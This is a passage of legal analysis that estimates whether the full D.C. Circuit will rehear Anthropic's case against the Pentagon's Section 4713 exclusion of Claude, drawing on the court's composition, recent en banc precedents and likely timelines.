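| Appointed by | Active judges |
|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | Henderson |
| Barack Obama | Srinivasan (chief judge), Millett, Pillard, Wilkins |
| Donald Trump | Katsas, Rao, Walker |
| Joe Biden | Childs, Pan, Garcia |

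If all eleven judges take part, Anthropic needs six votes. It still needs six if one judge recuses, because five out of ten is a tie. If two or three recuse, it needs five.

Katsas and Rao are unlikely to vote to rehear their own decision. Anthropic needs votes from five of the other eight judges if Henderson votes for rehearing, and six if she doesn't.

The party of the appointing president only weakly predicts these votes. Henderson, a Republican appointee, took Anthropic's side, which was unexpected given her record. In 2020, she joined Rao in ordering a judge to drop the prosecution of Trump's former national security adviser, as the Justice Department wanted, and she dissented when the full court reversed that order (*In re Flynn*).

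Her dissent in Anthropic's case does not mean she will vote for a rehearing either. In April 2025 she opposed having the full court intervene in a dispute over Trump's power to fire officials, because she thought only the Supreme Court could settle it. She could decide that Anthropic's case should also go straight to the justices.

Democratic appointees do not always vote together. In *Climate United*, the court ruled 6–4 against the government, according to JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds* (2026). Henderson took no part, which left seven Democratic and three Republican appointees, so at least one Democratic appointee must have voted with the minority.

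### Morse's forecast

In Lawfare on 20 November, Morse wrote that the full court would probably rehear Anthropic's case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favored the executive.

The full court's three reversals in eight years show that it is willing to overrule a panel in a politically charged case. Estimating how often it does so also requires counting the panel rulings for the executive that it left alone.

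One forecast about this case has already proved wrong. After the May hearing, Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* reported that the panel seemed likely to rule against the Pentagon. Bloomberg reported that the panel seemed likely to side with the Pentagon, which it did.

### Where the full court stepped in

*Climate United* began when the Environmental Protection Agency terminated $20 billion in climate grants. In September 2025, Katsas and Rao lifted an injunction that protected the money, over a dissent by Judge Pillard. They considered the dispute contractual, so they held that it belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. The full court vacated their judgment and later upheld the injunction "in its entirety", according to Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words*.

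*Climate United* is fairly similar to Anthropic's case. The same two judges formed the majority in both, and both times they treated a challenge to the government's use of its power as largely a contract dispute. But the legal question was different. The judges in *Climate United* disagreed about which court should hear the claims, whereas Congress has clearly sent Section 4713 cases to the D.C. Circuit. The government also did not defend the grant terminations in *Climate United* as necessary for national security.

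In August 2025, Katsas and Rao also formed the majority that lifted an injunction against mass layoffs at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They held that most of the employees' claims belonged in the separate system for federal personnel disputes, and that the other claims did not challenge a final decision a court could review, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Grants Rehearing En Banc in NTEU v. CFPB* (2025).

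The full court agreed in December to rehear that case. Its order also restored a block on layoffs that could have eliminated up to 90% of the staff, as Bloomberg Law's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump’s Bid to Dismantle CFPB* (2025) reported. The case is a weaker guide to Anthropic's because it was more urgent. The layoffs could have destroyed the agency before the judges finished with the case, whereas the exclusion of Claude has been in force since March and the Department has already moved to other models.

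The court more recently agreed to rehear a case closer to national security. In the D.C. Circuit's *In re Donald J. Trump* (2026), dated 22 June, a majority voted to rehear a case about a judge's inquiry into whether officials had defied his order on deportation flights. The administration's opponents had asked for the rehearing, so the panel had presumably sided with the administration. Claims about security and foreign affairs evidently did not deter the full court. But judges have a particular interest in making officials obey court orders, and a dispute over military software does not involve that interest.

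### Where it refused or divided

Courts ruled both for and against Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump fired from the National Labor Relations Board. In April 2025 the full court voted 7–4 to reinstate her and Cathy Harris, a member of another federal board, according to Roll Call's *Appeals court reinstates board members Trump fired* (2025). The seven Democratic appointees outvoted the four Republican ones.

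In December a divided panel upheld Wilcox's firing. A commentator for Reason (2025) called the case "a good candidate for rehearing (and reversal) en banc", given the court's composition. Wilcox petitioned for rehearing on 5 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Labor Board Member Denied Full DC Circuit Review of Firing* (2026) reports that the full court turned her down on 28 January.

When the full court refused to rehear the earlier case, the Supreme Court was about to rule on the President's removal power in another case, so the full court had little reason to decide the question first. No similar case about Section 4713 is before the justices. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that the full court will deny Anthropic's petition, but it shows that a favorable set of judges is not enough to get a rehearing.

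The full court considered two parts of a case separately in litigation over the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America. A panel had suspended parts of an injunction against the agency's dismantling. On 22 May 2025 the full court refused, without explanation, to change one part of that decision, according to Lawfare. It dealt with the dispute over withheld funding six days later. The judges could similarly take up only one of the arguments in Anthropic's petition.

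The full D.C. Circuit has also turned down a request from the administration. In *Perlmutter v. Blanche* (2025), it declined to reconsider an injunction that a panel had granted to Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, in her challenge to her dismissal. That refusal fits Morse's view that the court mainly corrects panels that favor the executive, but it also fits the court's usual reluctance to rehear cases.

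The rehearings make Morse's forecast plausible, although none of them concerned what the military may buy. They also involved questions about the courts' own authority, such as which claims courts can hear, and judges do not owe the Pentagon deference on those questions.

### What outside supporters add

On 20 October, Leon Panetta and other supporters urged a rehearing, saying that Anthropic's position strengthens the country's lead in AI and conforms with Catholic teaching, Law360 reported.

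Panetta is a former Secretary of Defense, so his support may reassure a judge who worries that ruling for Anthropic would mean overriding everyone with military experience. It does less to show "exceptional importance", which depends on how much the legal question matters beyond this dispute. The theologians' argument about Catholic teaching does even less, since it mostly concerns whether Anthropic was right to refuse the Department's terms.

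The technology industry's complaint is more relevant. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) quotes CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, as saying on the day of the panel's decision that the ruling "should alarm any government contractor". He warned that companies and investors would fear for their own businesses if they saw the government punish firms without proper process.

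This helps Anthropic show that other companies take the ruling seriously. But a trade association has an interest in limiting the government's power over its members, and Schruers did not identify another company that had faced the same treatment. Such examples could be hard to find even if the problem were real, because a supplier that gives in to a private threat has no exclusion to challenge and has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

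### The case for leaving the decision alone

Some judges who would overrule a panel on layoffs at a consumer agency may hesitate to do so on software for a military at war. In April the panel wrote that it does "not lightly override" the Department's national-security judgments. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* doubts that a stay would have forced the government to use Claude, but still agrees with the panel's caution.

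Deference to the Department gives the full court a stronger reason to avoid some of Anthropic's arguments than others. The court would have to examine the Department's technical and military judgments to decide whether Claude was dangerous enough to exclude. It would have to examine them much less to decide what "manipulate" means, or whether the Department should have shown Anthropic its reasons first.

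Judges may also prefer to wait because Hegseth's decision is the first known exclusion under Section 4713. Future cases could show whether agencies use the power against ordinary suppliers or only in unusual disputes like this one.

But waiting is less useful here than with most new laws, because no other appeals court can interpret the law differently and D.C. Circuit panels must now start from the majority's reading. If suppliers give in instead of suing, the next case could be years away.

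The practical stakes may look modest too. Anthropic accepts that the Department is free to buy its AI elsewhere, and the Department has already done so. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said at the May hearing that the government could decline to buy Claude without making a declaration that damages the company's reputation. A skeptical judge could respond that if Anthropic would lose the Department's business either way, a victory would mostly restore its reputation and its chance to work for other contractors. Those matter a great deal to Anthropic, but they are a weak reason for the full court to rehear the case unless the panel's rule also threatens other companies.

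The procedural history also makes rehearing less likely. Hegseth made one decision in March and another in June, the panel took several rounds of briefs, and the harmless-error ruling depends on how the two decisions relate to each other. A full court looking for a clear legal question might prefer a simpler case.

### An estimate

The chance of a rehearing looks close to even. A judge who often sides with the executive dissented, the full court has recently overruled the other two judges on the panel, and Anthropic has a serious argument that the panel departed from the court's precedents on notice. But judges tend to be most cautious about military decisions, and this case is less urgent than some the court has recently reheard. Morse could well be right that a rehearing is "likely", but the record supports a slightly less confident estimate.

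If the full court intervenes, due process is the most natural issue to take up, because the court could decide whether *Hesai* and the earlier designation cases required a hearing in March without deciding whether Claude was dangerous. Garcia, who wrote the *Hesai* opinion, has a vote.

The wait so far is mildly encouraging for Anthropic. By 5 December its petition had been waiting for 53 days, while the court rejected Wilcox's after 23. But Wilcox's petition was unusually easy to reject because of the pending Supreme Court case.

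### If the court refuses

If the full court refused to rehear the case, the exclusion and the panel's precedent would stay in place. Judges who disagreed could publish dissents, which would help Anthropic persuade the Supreme Court that the case is important.

If the refusal came on 15 December 2026, for example, Anthropic would have 90 days, until 15 March 2027, to petition the Supreme Court. A justice could extend the deadline by up to 60 days for good cause. At least four of the nine justices would have to vote to hear the case, and the Court accepts only a small fraction of petitions.

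A petition in March would probably be too late for the Supreme Court's current term, because the justices usually fill their spring calendar by January. They would be more likely to hear the case after October 2027 and might not decide it until the summer of 2028. The exclusion could stay in force until then.

### If the court agrees

*Climate United* offers a recent timetable for a full-court rehearing. The D.C. Circuit (2025) set the schedule in its order granting the rehearing.

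| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Grant of rehearing | December 2025 |
| Government's opening brief | 9 January 2026 |
| Main opposing brief | 2 February 2026 |
| Oral argument | 24 February 2026 |
| Judgment | 4 August 2026 |

If the court granted Anthropic's petition in mid-January 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would hear argument in late March and rule around the beginning of September. Anthropic would file the first brief this time, because it is challenging the decision.

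The court might take longer. It set a similarly fast schedule in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau case, where most of the agency's jobs were at stake. But the panel also put Anthropic's case on a fast schedule, and the judges could save time by using the briefs they already have.

Even if Anthropic won before the full court, contractors might not be able to return to Claude immediately. The government would probably ask the Supreme Court to step in, and the D.C. Circuit could delay the effect of its ruling in the meantime, as JURIST reported it did for the Environmental Protection Agency in *Climate United*. The justices could also suspend the ruling. In May 2025, about six weeks after the full court reinstated Wilcox and Harris, the Supreme Court allowed Trump to keep them out of office while their cases continued.
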